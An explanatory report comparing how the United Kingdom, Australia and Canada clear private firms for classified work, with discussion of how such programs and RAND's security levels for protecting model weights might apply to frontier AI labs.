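# How the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada Clear Private Firms for Classified Work, and What This Would Mean for Frontier AI Labs

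## What industrial security programs protect, and who runs them

The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada all run industrial security programs, which check private firms before they handle classified material and supervise them while they do. In Britain, a firm that passes receives a Facility Security Clearance (FSC), previously known for decades as List X, which confirms that a particular site may hold classified material. Australia grants firms membership of its Defence Industry Security Program (DISP). Canada screens firms and their staff through its Contract Security Program (CSP), and its separate Controlled Goods Program registers anyone who handles listed defence goods and technology. The American counterpart is the National Industrial Security Program.

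These programs developed around shipyards, aircraft makers and electronics firms. People who study the security of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now interested in these programs because the labs also hold something foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal. Rules for defence contractors only partly fit that problem because of what the programs exist to protect.

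### Why the state follows its secrets into private buildings

A government that does all its secret work in-house can rely on its own guards, safes, vetting officers and networks. When it hires a company to design a submarine's sonar, drawings and test data have to leave the building, and those protections no longer cover them. A foreign intelligence service will target the contractor if it is less well protected than the government. The government therefore writes its own security rules into the contract and sends people to check that the firm follows them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) requires suppliers to protect classified information at least as strictly as the government's own security standard demands. The ministry is concerned about state-sponsored espionage, and it lists disrupted military operations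 and widespread loss of life among the possible results of a security failure.

Officials in all three countries examine a firm's ownership, management, staff, buildings and computers. Someone with authority must answer for security. In Britain, one board member is responsible for it and a facility security controller does the daily work. People who will see classified material must go through government checks, called security vetting, to get a personal clearance at a stated level, and they also need a reason to see the material. Buildings need locks, alarms and visitor controls, and computers need equivalent protection because most classified material is now stored on them.

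Foreign ownership can undermine a firm's other security measures, because a foreign parent company may have the power to choose directors, and through them the staff who work on classified contracts. Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is the usual term for a foreign interest's power to direct a firm's decisions in ways that could harm national security, whether or not it uses that power.

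### The bodies in charge

In Britain the main body is the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), part of the Ministry of Defence. It accredits sites only for the ministry's own contracts and those of international defence organisations. Every other British department must accredit and supervise its own suppliers. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* page, the centre also helps British companies verify the security status of foreign facilities and citizens, approves hand-carrying classified material overseas, and processes visits by foreign nationals to cleared sites.

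Australia's equivalent is the Defence Industry Security Branch, which administers DISP from within the Department of Defence. Canada's program is run by a civilian department, Public Services and Procurement Canada, the federal government's central buyer, so it covers more than defence work. The department's *Security screening for government contracts* lists military plans and the financial records of Canadians as examples of what screening protects. A Canadian firm may therefore need screening for a contract that involves sensitive personal data but no military secrets. The CSP also screens Canadian organisations that want to take part in foreign government contracts.

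### Classification levels that do not quite match

The security requirements a firm must meet depend on the classification level of the material. The table matches the levels used by the three countries and the United States by the harm each government expects from disclosure. It is only a guide, since the agreements under which allies recognise each other's clearances set the legal equivalents.

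| Expected harm | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally grave harm to the nation | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET |
| Serious harm to the nation | SECRET | SECRET | SECRET | SECRET |
| Lesser harm to the nation | No separate level (CONFIDENTIAL until 2014) | PROTECTED | CONFIDENTIAL | CONFIDENTIAL |
| Sensitive, but outside the levels above | OFFICIAL, including OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | OFFICIAL: Sensitive | Protected A, B and C (a separate scale) | Controlled Unclassified Information |

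The levels in the top two rows are easy to match. Below them, Britain has only OFFICIAL, which covers most of what government produces; OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking within that level. An American or Canadian document marked CONFIDENTIAL therefore has no British equivalent. The ministry takes a cautious approach to this gap. A British site needs an FSC to hold British material at SECRET or above, but it needs one for foreign material at CONFIDENTIAL or above.

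"Protected" means different things in Australia and Canada. Australia's PROTECTED is a full security classification, one step below SECRET. Canada's Protected A, B and C belong to a separate scale, for information whose release would injure a person or an organisation rather than the national interest. The letters mark how severe the injury would be, and Protected C can cover information as sensitive as the identity of a police informant. Protected C sits low in the table only because the scale doesn't cover injury to the national interest.

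### From List X to Facility Security Clearance

The name List X dates from the 1930s. The list was secret, and the UK Ministry of Defence still forbids suppliers to advertise that they hold a clearance, arguing that publicity would draw attention to their sites. The Second World War led to wider security checks. A review of Lomas's history of British vetting, published by the CIA (2026), recounts the case of Douglas Springhall, a Communist Party official who obtained classified military information in 1943. His case accelerated checks at defence establishments and List X contractors.

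Britain replaced its classification scheme in 2014 and dropped CONFIDENTIAL, which raised the threshold for List X to SECRET. The name "List X" was replaced more gradually by "Facility Security Clearance" (FSC). The UK government's *Security Requirements for List X Contractors* (2014) uses the old name in its title. The UK government's *Industrial Security departmental responsibilities* (2018) uses both, calling the company a List X contractor and saying that its site has a Facility Security Clearance. In 2019 the technology trade body techUK combined the two names in the title of its guidance for members, *List X Facility Security Clearance Guidance*. The ministry published the first version of its current FSC guidance in January 2023. Its website now describes FSC as "formerly known as 'List X'", but still offers an application form for a ListXtranet account.

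Only the terminology changed, and Britain now uses the same term as other countries. In both 2018 and 2024, the clearance applied to a site rather than a whole company, and a firm needed it to keep classified material on its own premises.

### Model weights and the RAND security levels

Model weights, the numbers that an AI model acquires in training, are a different kind of asset, and the one that matters most at a frontier lab. RUSI (2026), the London defence think tank, defines a model as the trained artefact, a neural network with its architecture (the structure that developers fix before training) and its weights. A product such as a chatbot is a larger system built around the model. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

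The standard work on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It argues for concentrating on weights because a thief who steals them avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would also need the architecture, but that is a much smaller secret and he might be able to infer it from the weights. By the time RAND published the paper, at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly; the paper cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

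A company whose model weights are stolen loses its investment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the company's government could also lose what may be years of technological lead over a rival state. The thief could also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests and pass on the unrestricted version. None of this applies to a model whose developer has published the weights, since there is no point in guarding what anyone can download.

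Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They identified 38 routes by which an attacker might reach the weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources. Each class defines a security level (SL). A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. SL3 is for attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees. SL4 is for standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. The most capable states can run more than a hundred of these operations a year. SL5 is for the few operations to which those states give top priority, and RAND claims only that a system at this level could plausibly thwart most of them.

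The upper levels overlap considerably with industrial security. At SL3, a lab should follow the US cyber security rules for contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information, and run an insider threat program. SL4 adds vetting of investors and others in positions of influence, which again concerns ownership. At SL5, protection should match US requirements for Top Secret material in the most restricted compartments. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that a lab would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

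These levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them by experiment. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the measures as benchmarks and said it did not intend them to be a complete standard. Model weights are also harder to isolate than drawings in a defence contractor's locked office, because customers expect to use a commercial model over the internet at any hour. The weights therefore have to be on machines that outsiders can reach, at least indirectly.

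The scale comes from the 2024 report, and later work has built on it. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI in May 2025, the speaker said that labs' model weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, later proposed a national effort in the United States to reach the top level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the labs, produced a first draft of a standard in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, in buildings that follow the construction rules for US intelligence facilities.

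In July 2026, RAND extended its framework in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026). The report renamed the original levels, which cover weights, as WSL1 to WSL5 and added a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for the techniques and know-how that make models better. These insights are worth stealing because algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. They are also harder to protect than weights, because a researcher can reveal one in a short conversation. The report recommends compartments, so that few people know the whole of anything important. Compartments have long been standard in classified work but would be a difficult change for a research lab.

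### Whose secret it is

Under British policy, government departments own the classified assets they give to a supplier and those the supplier generates under the contract. A commercial model's weights belong to the company that trained it, and no official has classified them. The ministry grants an FSC only to a firm with a legitimate reason to keep assets classified above OFFICIAL on its premises, so a lab with only its own weights to guard does not qualify. The Official Secrets Act likewise applies to a ministry supplier through a security aspects letter, in which the contracting authority defines which parts of the work are secret. A lab could therefore hold a clearance for one floor in London and pass every inspection while keeping its weights in a data centre that inspectors have no reason to visit.

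The UK Ministry of Defence says suppliers can use the same controls to protect their own technology, but it does not require them to. A model that a lab adapts for the ministry with secret data would seem to count as an asset generated under contract, and so be the government's to protect. But the adapted model would consist largely of what the lab had already trained for its commercial customers, so a spy who wanted the underlying capability could try to steal the commercial version instead.

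The draft SL5 standard is the clearest attempt so far to adapt government security rules to a private company's own secrets. Where the American building rules refer to classified information, Thiergart and colleagues substitute "SL5-protected information", which the company designates. The company's own chief security officer or a site security manager approves its rooms in place of the government accreditor, and an in-house clearance replaces the state's. They call this vetting scheme the strongest approximation of government clearance that the private sector can manage, but leave open whether it is strong enough. If it isn't, they see three ways to involve the state: contracts for classified work, arrangements for sharing information, or new legal powers.

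## How a firm gets in: sponsorship by contract or open membership

A British firm can get a Facility Security Clearance only if a sponsor, meaning a body with classified work to place, requests it on the firm's behalf. Canada has followed much the same rule since 2022. Australia, by contrast, began in 2019 to let any Australian business apply to join DISP, with or without a defence contract.

### Britain: a sponsor first, a clearance before award

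The UK Ministry of Defence accepts four kinds of sponsor:

- a British government department or agency
- a supplier that already holds an FSC and wants to subcontract classified work, if the government body behind the contract agrees
- an overseas government that has a bilateral security agreement or arrangement with Britain
- an international organisation such as NATO

A cleared supplier seeks the government's agreement through the F1686 procedure, set out in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026).

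Firms without a clearance may still bid. The ministry says the system follows free-trade principles, so a clearance gives a bidder no preference. Officials may not favour cleared firms when they draw up a shortlist, a rule the ministry says is meant to avoid legal challenge. Most of the risk comes later, when secret material arrives at the supplier's building, and nobody may award the contract until that site has its FSC. If the Industry Security Assurance Centre refuses the clearance, the contracting authority must either choose another bidder or run the tender again.

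Officials sometimes need to discuss secrets with a firm before there is a tender. If the firm is not cleared, they can show classified material on government premises to staff who have passed the right personal checks, but they cannot send any of it to the firm.

Other tenders require bidders to take classified material away and study it, and the centre can grant a provisional FSC for these. It makes enquiries about the firm with outside organisations, and the staff who will see the material go through their own checks. An adviser may also assess the building if the contracting authority wants this. How secure the building must be depends on the risk the authority will accept for that tender, so the centre must reassess the site if the firm wins. The authority releases the invitation to tender only once the provisional FSC is in place.

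The ministry charges nothing for an FSC, but suppliers pay for any changes to their buildings and systems. Officials must tell bidders in writing what protection the contract will need, so that bidders can include the cost in their bids. A newcomer still carries a risk that a cleared competitor does not, because it has to bring its site up to standard after the ministry has selected it but before it has a contract.

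### Canada: the restriction of 2022

Canada used to screen suppliers much more freely. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Phase 2 of changes to the security screening process* reports that, over five years, close to 90% of the organisations the department screened had no link to a contract or subcontract with security requirements. Fewer than 20% of the individuals it screened had worked on one. The department stopped screening so freely because it concluded that the unnecessary work was delaying everyone else and weakening the security of Canadian industry.

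Since 2 May 2022, the CSP has therefore limited screening mainly to firms taking part in a procurement with security requirements. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *About organization security screening* (2025) lists as eligible:

- firms that have bid for a federal contract with security requirements
- firms about to receive such a contract or subcontract
- parties to leases with security requirements
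- participants in multinational programs
- participants in activities that foreign governments or bodies such as NATO sponsor
- suppliers from underrepresented groups

A firm must also be formed or incorporated in Canada, have a physical location there and be registered to do business there.

Eligible firms still need a sponsor. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Sponsorship process*, the sponsor can be a federal procurement, security or project officer, or a cleared prime contractor that needs a subcontractor. For international contracts, it can be a foreign government or its designated security authority. Only underrepresented suppliers can get screening before they enter any procurement, and a federal sponsor must still show that the screening serves a minister's mandate letter or another government priority.

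Bidders normally have until the contract is awarded to obtain their clearance. Those who need sensitive documents to prepare a bid can ask the procurement officer to request a provisional clearance. The CSP then screens the firm's security officer, one senior official and the people preparing the bid. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Obtain a security screening for your organization* says this clearance lasts only as long as the solicitation.

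Canada's rule is looser than Britain's in one respect, because an unsuccessful bidder may finish the screening and keep the result for a while. A designated organisation screening, for contracts at the Protected level, lasts two years, and a facility security clearance, for classified work, lasts one. The department then ends the clearance unless the firm has relevant work or is bidding for more. A firm that keeps bidding could therefore stay cleared for years without winning a contract.

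A very small firm can also start as a subcontractor without its own clearance if a prime contractor requests and holds personal screenings for a few of its staff. The work must then take place at a government site or at the prime contractor's approved premises, and no sensitive material may go to the subcontractor's office. Fasken's *Further Changes To The Contract Security Program's Organization Security Screening Process* (2022), a law firm's account of the reform, cautions that this option will not suit every subcontractor and needs to be assessed case by case.

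### Australia: membership without a contract

The Australian Department of Defence's governing policy, *Defence Industry Security Program*, dates the launch of the program's reform to 9 April 2019. The current version, from January 2026, opens membership to any Australian business that wants to join the defence supply chain and states that the business does not need a contract with Defence.

For some firms membership is compulsory. They are those that:

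- must handle classified information or assets, from PROTECTED upwards
- work with weapons or explosive ordnance, whether they sell, service, warehouse or carry them
- are hired to keep Defence sites secure
- belong to the approved Australian community under the defence trade treaty with the United States
- have a Defence contract that makes membership a condition

Two kinds of firm need not join: those whose staff handle classified information only inside Defence facilities, using Defence equipment and networks, and those whose accreditation Australia recognises under an agreement with another country.

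Open membership lets firms join without a contract, but not every business can qualify to hold secrets. The department tells firms without a contract to apply for Entry Level, the lowest of four levels, in every area of security. Applicants for a higher level must justify it, for example by citing a highly classified project. The rule is stricter for computer systems, where new applicants can seek only Entry Level unless they already have Defence accreditation or a current contract explicitly requires a higher level.

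This makes sense, since the levels follow the government's classifications and a firm without a contract has no classified material to store. The higher levels can also require Defence to accredit buildings and computer systems, which would waste its assessors' time if the firm never won any work. Even for Entry Level, Defence vets the firm's nominated security staff, examines its cyber security and foreign ownership, reviews its security documents and interviews its security officers. Defence charges no membership fee, so the cost of meeting the standards is the main deterrent to speculative applications.

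### The backlog that followed

The Australian National Audit Office counted 657 firms that received DISP membership between April 2019 and June 2021. Applications took an average of 6.6 months between April 2019 and January 2021. iTnews' *Defence blind on contractor security clearances* reported that the auditors attributed the backlog partly to the decision to open the program and called the preparations for its expansion "inadequate". Defence introduced surge arrangements in January 2021, which sped up processing.

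By July 2025, the Australian Department of Defence was again reporting a backlog, which it blamed on high demand and a change in the way it ran the program. The program had over 1,400 members, and Defence expected it to have 2,000 before the end of the year. A government notice republished in *Defence Industry Security Program*, a page on the website of AIDN, an association of defence companies, described a special queue for urgent cases. To enter this queue, a firm needed the endorsement of a Defence official at the equivalent of one-star rank or above. Defence took about 90 days to process these applications, counted from the day it assigned an officer.

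In September 2026 the Australian Department of Defence still had a backlog of applications, although it said that every current application now had a processing officer. It had removed the membership figures from its application page, so it is unclear whether the program reached 2,000 members. The department gives priority to firms that have current Defence contracts or subcontracts, take part in tenders or panels, support the defence supply chain, or fit key government initiatives. Firms that only want to be ready for future work are likely to wait longest.

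Tougher cyber security rules have added to the load. Since 15 November 2025, the Australian Department of Defence has required every member to meet Maturity Level 2 of the Essential Eight, the government's baseline cyber security measures. It previously assessed firms against only four of the eight. To reduce delays, Defence now offers conditional membership to applicants that have not yet completed their plan for reaching the standard. Existing members that have submitted a plan and are waiting for an assessment can have another 12 months.

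Defence's January 2026 policy requires firms to demonstrate the security standards for their level before they receive membership. Conditional membership relaxes this requirement by letting a firm join while part of that work is unfinished. This shortens the wait, but it also makes a membership certificate weaker evidence that the firm's networks are secure.

Canada publishes figures that allow a rough comparison. The UK Ministry of Defence does not appear to publish a processing time for FSCs.

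| Type of approval | What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, designated organisation screening | Average for simple requests before the 2022 reform took effect | 50 business days |
| Canada, facility security clearance | Average for simple requests before the 2022 reform took effect | 124 business days |
| Canada, designated organisation screening | Current estimate | Up to 4 months |
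| Canada, facility security clearance | Current estimate | 6 months or more |
| Australia, DISP membership | Average, April 2019 to January 2021 | 6.6 months |
| Australia, DISP priority applications | Estimate in use by mid-2025, after Defence assigns an officer | About 90 days |

Canada expected its restriction to cut the wait for simple requests to 30 business days for most designated organisation screenings and 75 for most facility clearances. There is no sign of this in the current estimates, although they cover complicated firms as well as simple ones. There is also no evidence in them that a closed program is faster than an open one. Canada's wait for a facility clearance is about as long as Australia's average was just after it opened DISP, but the Australian figure is old and combines all membership levels.

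### Real need against readiness

Sponsorship keeps the number of cleared firms close to the number that need clearance. Each additional cleared firm takes up investigators' time and needs continuing supervision by officials. Canada's 90% figure is the best evidence that a looser system wastes effort, but it probably overstates the waste. The figure counts firms that never worked on a relevant contract. Some of them may have bid and lost, and clearing those firms would still have helped a government that wanted competition for its contracts.

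Public Services and Procurement Canada also argued that its reform brought Canada into line with over 30 like-minded countries, and that clearances everywhere depend on a demonstrated need. Australia is at least a partial exception, because it requires a demonstrated need for the higher levels of DISP but not for Entry Level.

Sponsorship can trap newcomers, who need a clearance to win work but cannot get one until they have work. The Government of Canada's *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026) reports this complaint from its consultations with industry and others. Participants said that firms' inability to obtain clearances before they had contracts kept them out of early research and development, especially where a project required a clearance before bidding. The participants have an interest in easier access, and the strategy does not say how many firms lost work this way. In response,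 the government promised money for faster personnel clearances and a standard process for accrediting secure facilities. Faster processing would shorten the wait, but a firm would still need a sponsor.

In principle, Britain and Canada avoid the trap by letting uncleared firms bid. This helps once a tender exists, but it does less for a firm that wants to learn about the military's needs a year earlier, when officials are still deciding what to buy. Timing is another obstacle, and *Time To Get Ready* (2026), by the Canadian law firm MLT Aikins, warns that officials will not hurry an approval because a bid deadline is near. Britain also bans favouring cleared firms, but the ban has limits because the ministry prefers to keep classified tender material at sites that already have approval.

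Open membership lets a firm improve its security before it handles classified material. Members must report security incidents, submit an annual security report and accept audits, so companies that have never done classified work can learn its habits. This is the strongest argument for Australia's approach, but membership totals cannot prove it because they don't measure how well members would resist an attack. Applications from firms without contracts also take up the time of assessors who must clear firms with urgent ones. Defence now ranks applicants largely by whether they have work, which is close to the test it removed in 2019. Firms without a contract can still apply in Australia, though they are assessed last, whereas in Britain they cannot apply at all.

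Entry Level membership of DISP is therefore the only one of these routes that a firm with no classified contract can start by itself without bidding for work. The firm would need an Australian business registration and security officers able to obtain Australian clearances. In Canada, it would ordinarily have to bid for work with security requirements or find a prime contractor that needed it, and in Britain it would have to wait for a sponsor. A frontier lab with only commercial customers could thus apply in Australia through a subsidiary, even though its London office could not apply in Britain. Entry Level membership would not authorise the subsidiary to hold classified material, however.

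## How a British site is accredited and inspected

A British firm that has a sponsor and has won a classified tender cannot sign the contract until the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) grants a Facility Security Clearance (FSC) to the building where the firm will keep the material. This procedure comes from version 1.4 of the Ministry of Defence's FSC policy, which dates from March 2024 and appears to still be in force. The change log on the ministry's ISAC web page, last updated in April 2026, lists no later revision of the policy. The ministry's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), a running list of notices to suppliers, still included the original 2023 notice about the policy in June 2026.

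### Why the clearance covers one site

A contract at SECRET, or at CONFIDENTIAL for foreign material, requires an FSC only if the firm must do the work or store the material on its own premises. If the firm's engineers read the documents inside a government building instead, the firm needs vetted staff but no FSC.

Much of what ISAC certifies is specific to a building, such as its locks, its alarms and who can enter. A company might have a guarded workshop in one city and a floor above a shared reception in another, and approval of the workshop would not show that the floor is secure. Large suppliers may therefore need several clearances. Dstl, the ministry's science and technology laboratory, sponsors an FSC for the specific site where a supplier will do the work. If a firm does classified work in only part of a building, it must keep uncleared visitors out of that part.

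Other checks concern the whole company, including its owners and directors. The UK government's *Industrial Security* (2018) said that one purpose of List X was to avoid duplicate checks on companies and employees. A firm's second site should therefore take less work to accredit than its first, although somebody still has to inspect the building.

### From the application form to the clearance

The firm starts with the Government Industry Security Assurance form. According to the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC)'s *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Accreditation and Ongoing Assurance Guide* (2021), officials use it to find out who owns the firm, who sits on its board and which contracts the application relates to. The firm must give details of anyone who holds more than a fifth of its shares or loans. It must also state how long it has occupied each address, which speeds up the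 checks if it has just moved. A company office holder must sign the declaration; security controllers cannot. In 2021 ISAC still asked for a posted copy with handwritten signatures.

ISAC then asks other organisations about the firm's competence and reliability. The current policy does not name them, but the UK government's 2018 guidance listed the Security Service (MI5), the export control authority and HM Revenue and Customs, along with financial checks. Under that guidance, officials might also search police records. If a firm had foreign owners or directors, they might consult the security authorities of the countries concerned, which could delay approval.

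When there is worrying information, ISAC assesses the risk and consults other authorities where necessary before deciding whether to refuse. It records the reasons for its decision but may withhold them from the firm on national security grounds. A firm can therefore lose a contract without learning why, and the policy sets out no appeal procedure.

ISAC also appoints a Security Advisor, who reviews the site's physical security, its management and its procedures, and tells the firm what to improve. Once the firm has made the improvements, ISAC confirms the clearance in a letter to the firm's security controller or the responsible board member. It also informs the local police Special Branch and counter-terrorism security advisers.

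Under the 2018 guidance, a department could award a contract based on a provisional clearance and review the site afterwards. The review now comes before the award, so the ministry no longer risks signing a contract with a firm whose site turns out to be unsuitable.

### After the contract award

The Security Advisor visits again after the firm has signed the contract but before any work above OFFICIAL begins. The visit includes a briefing for the board member and the controller, and a risk assessment that weighs the threats against the value of the assets. The advisor may recommend further protection, including structural alterations, barriers or detection systems, so a firm that has already paid for one set of improvements could have to pay for more.

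The firm pays for these changes, but it may not have to buy everything. The policy mentions security equipment lent by the contracting authority, which must recover it when the contract ends. Staff are a continuing expense. The UK government's *Clearance and classification* warns that managing clearances takes substantial staff time and software, and should not be a side activity. Firms can hire specialists to handle sponsorship and applications, but the government still does the vetting.

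The firm must also write security instructions for its employees, which the managing director signs. The ministry wants these classified as low as practicable so that the staff who need them can read them.

### The people responsible

The UK Ministry of Defence requires four roles at every supplier with an FSC and adds two for particular kinds of material.

| Role | When the firm needs it | Main duties |
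|---|---|---|
| Board Level Contact | Always | Controls security policy, approves the company's security instructions and reports changes in ownership or control |
| Facility Security Controller | Always | Runs security from day to day, trains staff, plans protection for new contracts and reports breaches |
| Personnel Security Controller | Always | Decides which employees to put forward for vetting and keeps a record of their clearances |
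| Cyber Security Officer | Always | Reviews compliance and manages cyber incidents |
| Crypto Custodian | If the site holds cryptographic material | Controls its receipt, storage, distribution and disposal |
| Atomic Liaison Officer | If the firm needs access to ATOMIC information | Oversees the measures that protect it |

The Board Level Contact and the two controllers must obtain and keep personal clearances and meet nationality rules. One person can hold both controller posts, but a large supplier must have a full-time Facility Security Controller with supporting staff. Directors can delegate the daily work to the controller, but the whole board remains contractually responsible.

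### How the firm learns what is secret

Staff at a cleared site need to know which parts of a project they have to protect, so the contracting authority issues a Security Aspects Letter that lists each sensitive aspect of the work and its classification. The Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026) requires a letter for tenders and contracts with aspects at OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above. The firm must sign an acknowledgement before work begins.

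The ministry gives the example of a radio transmitter that is not secret in itself but operates at a SECRET frequency. During manufacture, the firm needs to protect only the components that would let someone work out the frequency. The transmitter becomes SECRET during assembly and then needs protection as a whole. If someone would have to take it apart to discover the frequency, the firm may only have to prevent that, and could let people see the outside.

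This approach works well for equipment with separate parts, but it would be harder to apply to an AI model that a lab had trained on secret data, because training spreads what the model learns across its weights. The authority would probably have to classify the whole adapted model.

Each contract needs its own letter, even if it continues earlier work, and a supplier that subcontracts classified work must issue a letter to its subcontractor. The authority must review the letter at least once a year and whenever it amends the contract. A firm can challenge a classification, and the ministry promises that doing so will not harm the firm's interests. That promise matters because over-classification costs the firm money, but a supplier may hesitate to argue with its customer.

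The letter brings the firm under the Official Secrets Act and puts its special security obligations into effect. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, these obligations apply only once the authority has put them in writing.

### Personnel assurance

A supplier with an FSC also has to go through Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), which applies to the organisation rather than to a site. IPSA lets a firm sponsor its own workers for government vetting instead of relying on the contracting authority. Officials still decide whether each person gets a clearance. A firm can hold IPSA without an FSC if it supplies vetted staff but keeps no classified material.

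In return, the firm must monitor the people it has sponsored, a duty officials call aftercare. It reports serious incidents and changes in personal circumstances, counts trips to countries the government considers high threat, and looks for behaviour that might make someone vulnerable to coercion. These duties also cover people the firm has sponsored at other companies. The UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021) also requires an insider threat assessment, security training and a disciplinary policy linked to staff welfare.

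The firm needs at least 20 vetted people, or a forecast that it will have 20 within three years. It is unclear how this fits with the requirement that every FSC supplier undertake IPSA, since a small workshop may never need that many. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *IPSA PRF Guide* (2021) describes a plan to bring in existing FSC holders first, in batches over three years from late 2021.

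The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) reviews IPSA firms annually and reassesses them every three years. For the annual review, the firm records its numbers of clearances, incidents and risk reviews in a spreadsheet. For the three-yearly reassessment, ISAC asks for policies and evidence that staff follow them, but tells firms not to send live registers of incidents or vetted staff. This limits the spread of sensitive personal data but makes ISAC more reliant on the firm's own summary. Officials can check that summary to some extent by asking to see the records when they visit.

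The scoring criteria are not public. ISAC can withdraw IPSA at any time, and the firm has no right of appeal. A firm that loses IPSA has to ask its contracting authority to sponsor any further vetting.

### Remote work and visitors

The Facility Security Controller can let staff work remotely on material up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE under conditions set by the UK Ministry of Defence. At SECRET or above, the ministry rarely permits remote work, and never without prior written consent from the ISAC Security Advisor. Researchers on a SECRET project at an AI lab therefore could not ordinarily access it from home or while travelling.

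Visitors to classified areas need a clearance, a reason to see the material and prior approval for its release. If a visit by a journalist, a customer or the local member of parliament might expose classified material, the controller must consult both the contracting authority and ISAC. Safety inspectors have a legal right to enter, but the firm can escort them and cover up equipment. The policy also explains how to receive foreign arms control inspectors and advises suppliers to assume that each team includes at least one intelligence officer.

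### Inspections between contracts and changes

ISAC visits a site every two years if it holds material up to SECRET and every year if it holds TOP SECRET. A firm can move offices or replace its computer network between visits, so the scheme depends heavily on the firm reporting changes honestly and promptly. The firm must immediately tell ISAC and the contracting authority about changes that might affect security, including changes of ownership, premises, computer systems or security controllers. ISAC repeats its checks if the ownership or executive board structure changes.

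It also depends on ISAC having enough staff. ISAC assigns most of its advisors by region, and one region covers London and the south-east of England. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that "current resource issues" may prevent quick approval of urgent requests to transport classified material. The same warning appears in an August 2025 copy of the page, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Equipment and Support Principal Security Advisor* (2025), so either the shortage has lasted or nobody has removed the notice. Because the warning concerns transport, it is only weak evidence that inspections are also affected.

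Other departments inspect their own suppliers, so a lab with a classified contract from a civilian department might deal with a different inspectorate. An undated Cabinet Office page about the UK Ministry of Defence centre describes plans for trials in smaller departments and expansion across government within three years.

### What happens after a breach

The Facility Security Controller must report a breach to the contracting authority immediately, investigate it, record the outcome and send the authority a full report. Incidents involving classified material are also reported to the ministry's warning and reporting centre for the defence industry. The department that owns the material leads the investigation into any breach or compromise. If a firm merely falls short of the standards, ISAC usually works with it on remedies.

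For serious failures, the UK Ministry of Defence can impose financial penalties under the contract, terminate the contract or withdraw the FSC. Losing the FSC could cost a defence supplier more than a financial penalty, because the supplier could no longer keep classified material at that site for any customer. The ministry must inform the Cabinet Office if it ends a contract because the supplier broke the security conditions.

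The ministry says that a severe enough breach can lead to prosecution under the Official Secrets Act 1989 or the National Security Act 2023. The 2023 Act replaced the Official Secrets Acts of 1911 to 1939.

### Why firms must keep the clearance quiet

The fact that a firm holds an FSC is OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The firm may tell only government personnel and other suppliers with an FSC. It may not advertise its FSC, including in recruitment notices and exhibition material, and a similar ban applies to IPSA. The ministry must clear applications for the King's Awards for Enterprise, a set of national business prizes, if they have security implications.

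The ministry argues that publicity attracts attention to a site. This argument is sound for a small supplier that nobody would otherwise suspect of holding secrets, but weaker for a well-known arms manufacturer. Secrecy also means that investors and commercial customers cannot look up a firm's status in an official register. A frontier lab that obtained an FSC could not cite it to reassure the public about its security, and journalists could not confirm it with the ministry.

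Outsiders also have little basis for judging the scheme as a whole. Neither the FSC policy nor ISAC's web page gives the number of cleared sites, the proportion that fail inspections or the number of clearances withdrawn. They describe what inspectors are supposed to do, but not how often inspectors find serious faults or whether firms correct them. Australia's national auditors published totals for DISP, and Britain could publish inspection totals without naming suppliers.

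## Australia's four membership levels and what each demands

Australia's DISP rates a firm separately in four domains: security governance, personnel security, physical security, and information and cyber security. In each domain, a firm can hold Entry Level, Level 1, Level 2 or Level 3. The same four ratings apply to all of a member's Defence contracts.

### Levels and domains

The table lists the main requirements in the Australian Department of Defence's January 2026 policy. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

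| Level and highest classification | Governance | Personnel | Physical | Information and cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry: OFFICIAL: Sensitive | Chief Security Officer, Security Officer, security policies and registers | Employee screening to the Australian standard; no power to sponsor clearances | Access controls at each site | Essential Eight at Maturity Level 2 on systems used to correspond with Defence |
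| Level 1: PROTECTED | Register of staff the firm has sponsored | Firm may sponsor Baseline clearances | One site accredited for PROTECTED | One system accredited for PROTECTED |
| Level 2: SECRET | Officer able to manage security up to SECRET | Firm may sponsor up to Negative Vetting 1 | One site accredited for SECRET | One network accredited for SECRET |
| Level 3: TOP SECRET | Senior official's endorsement for certain steps | Firm may sponsor up to Negative Vetting 2 | One site accredited for TOP SECRET | One network accredited for TOP SECRET |

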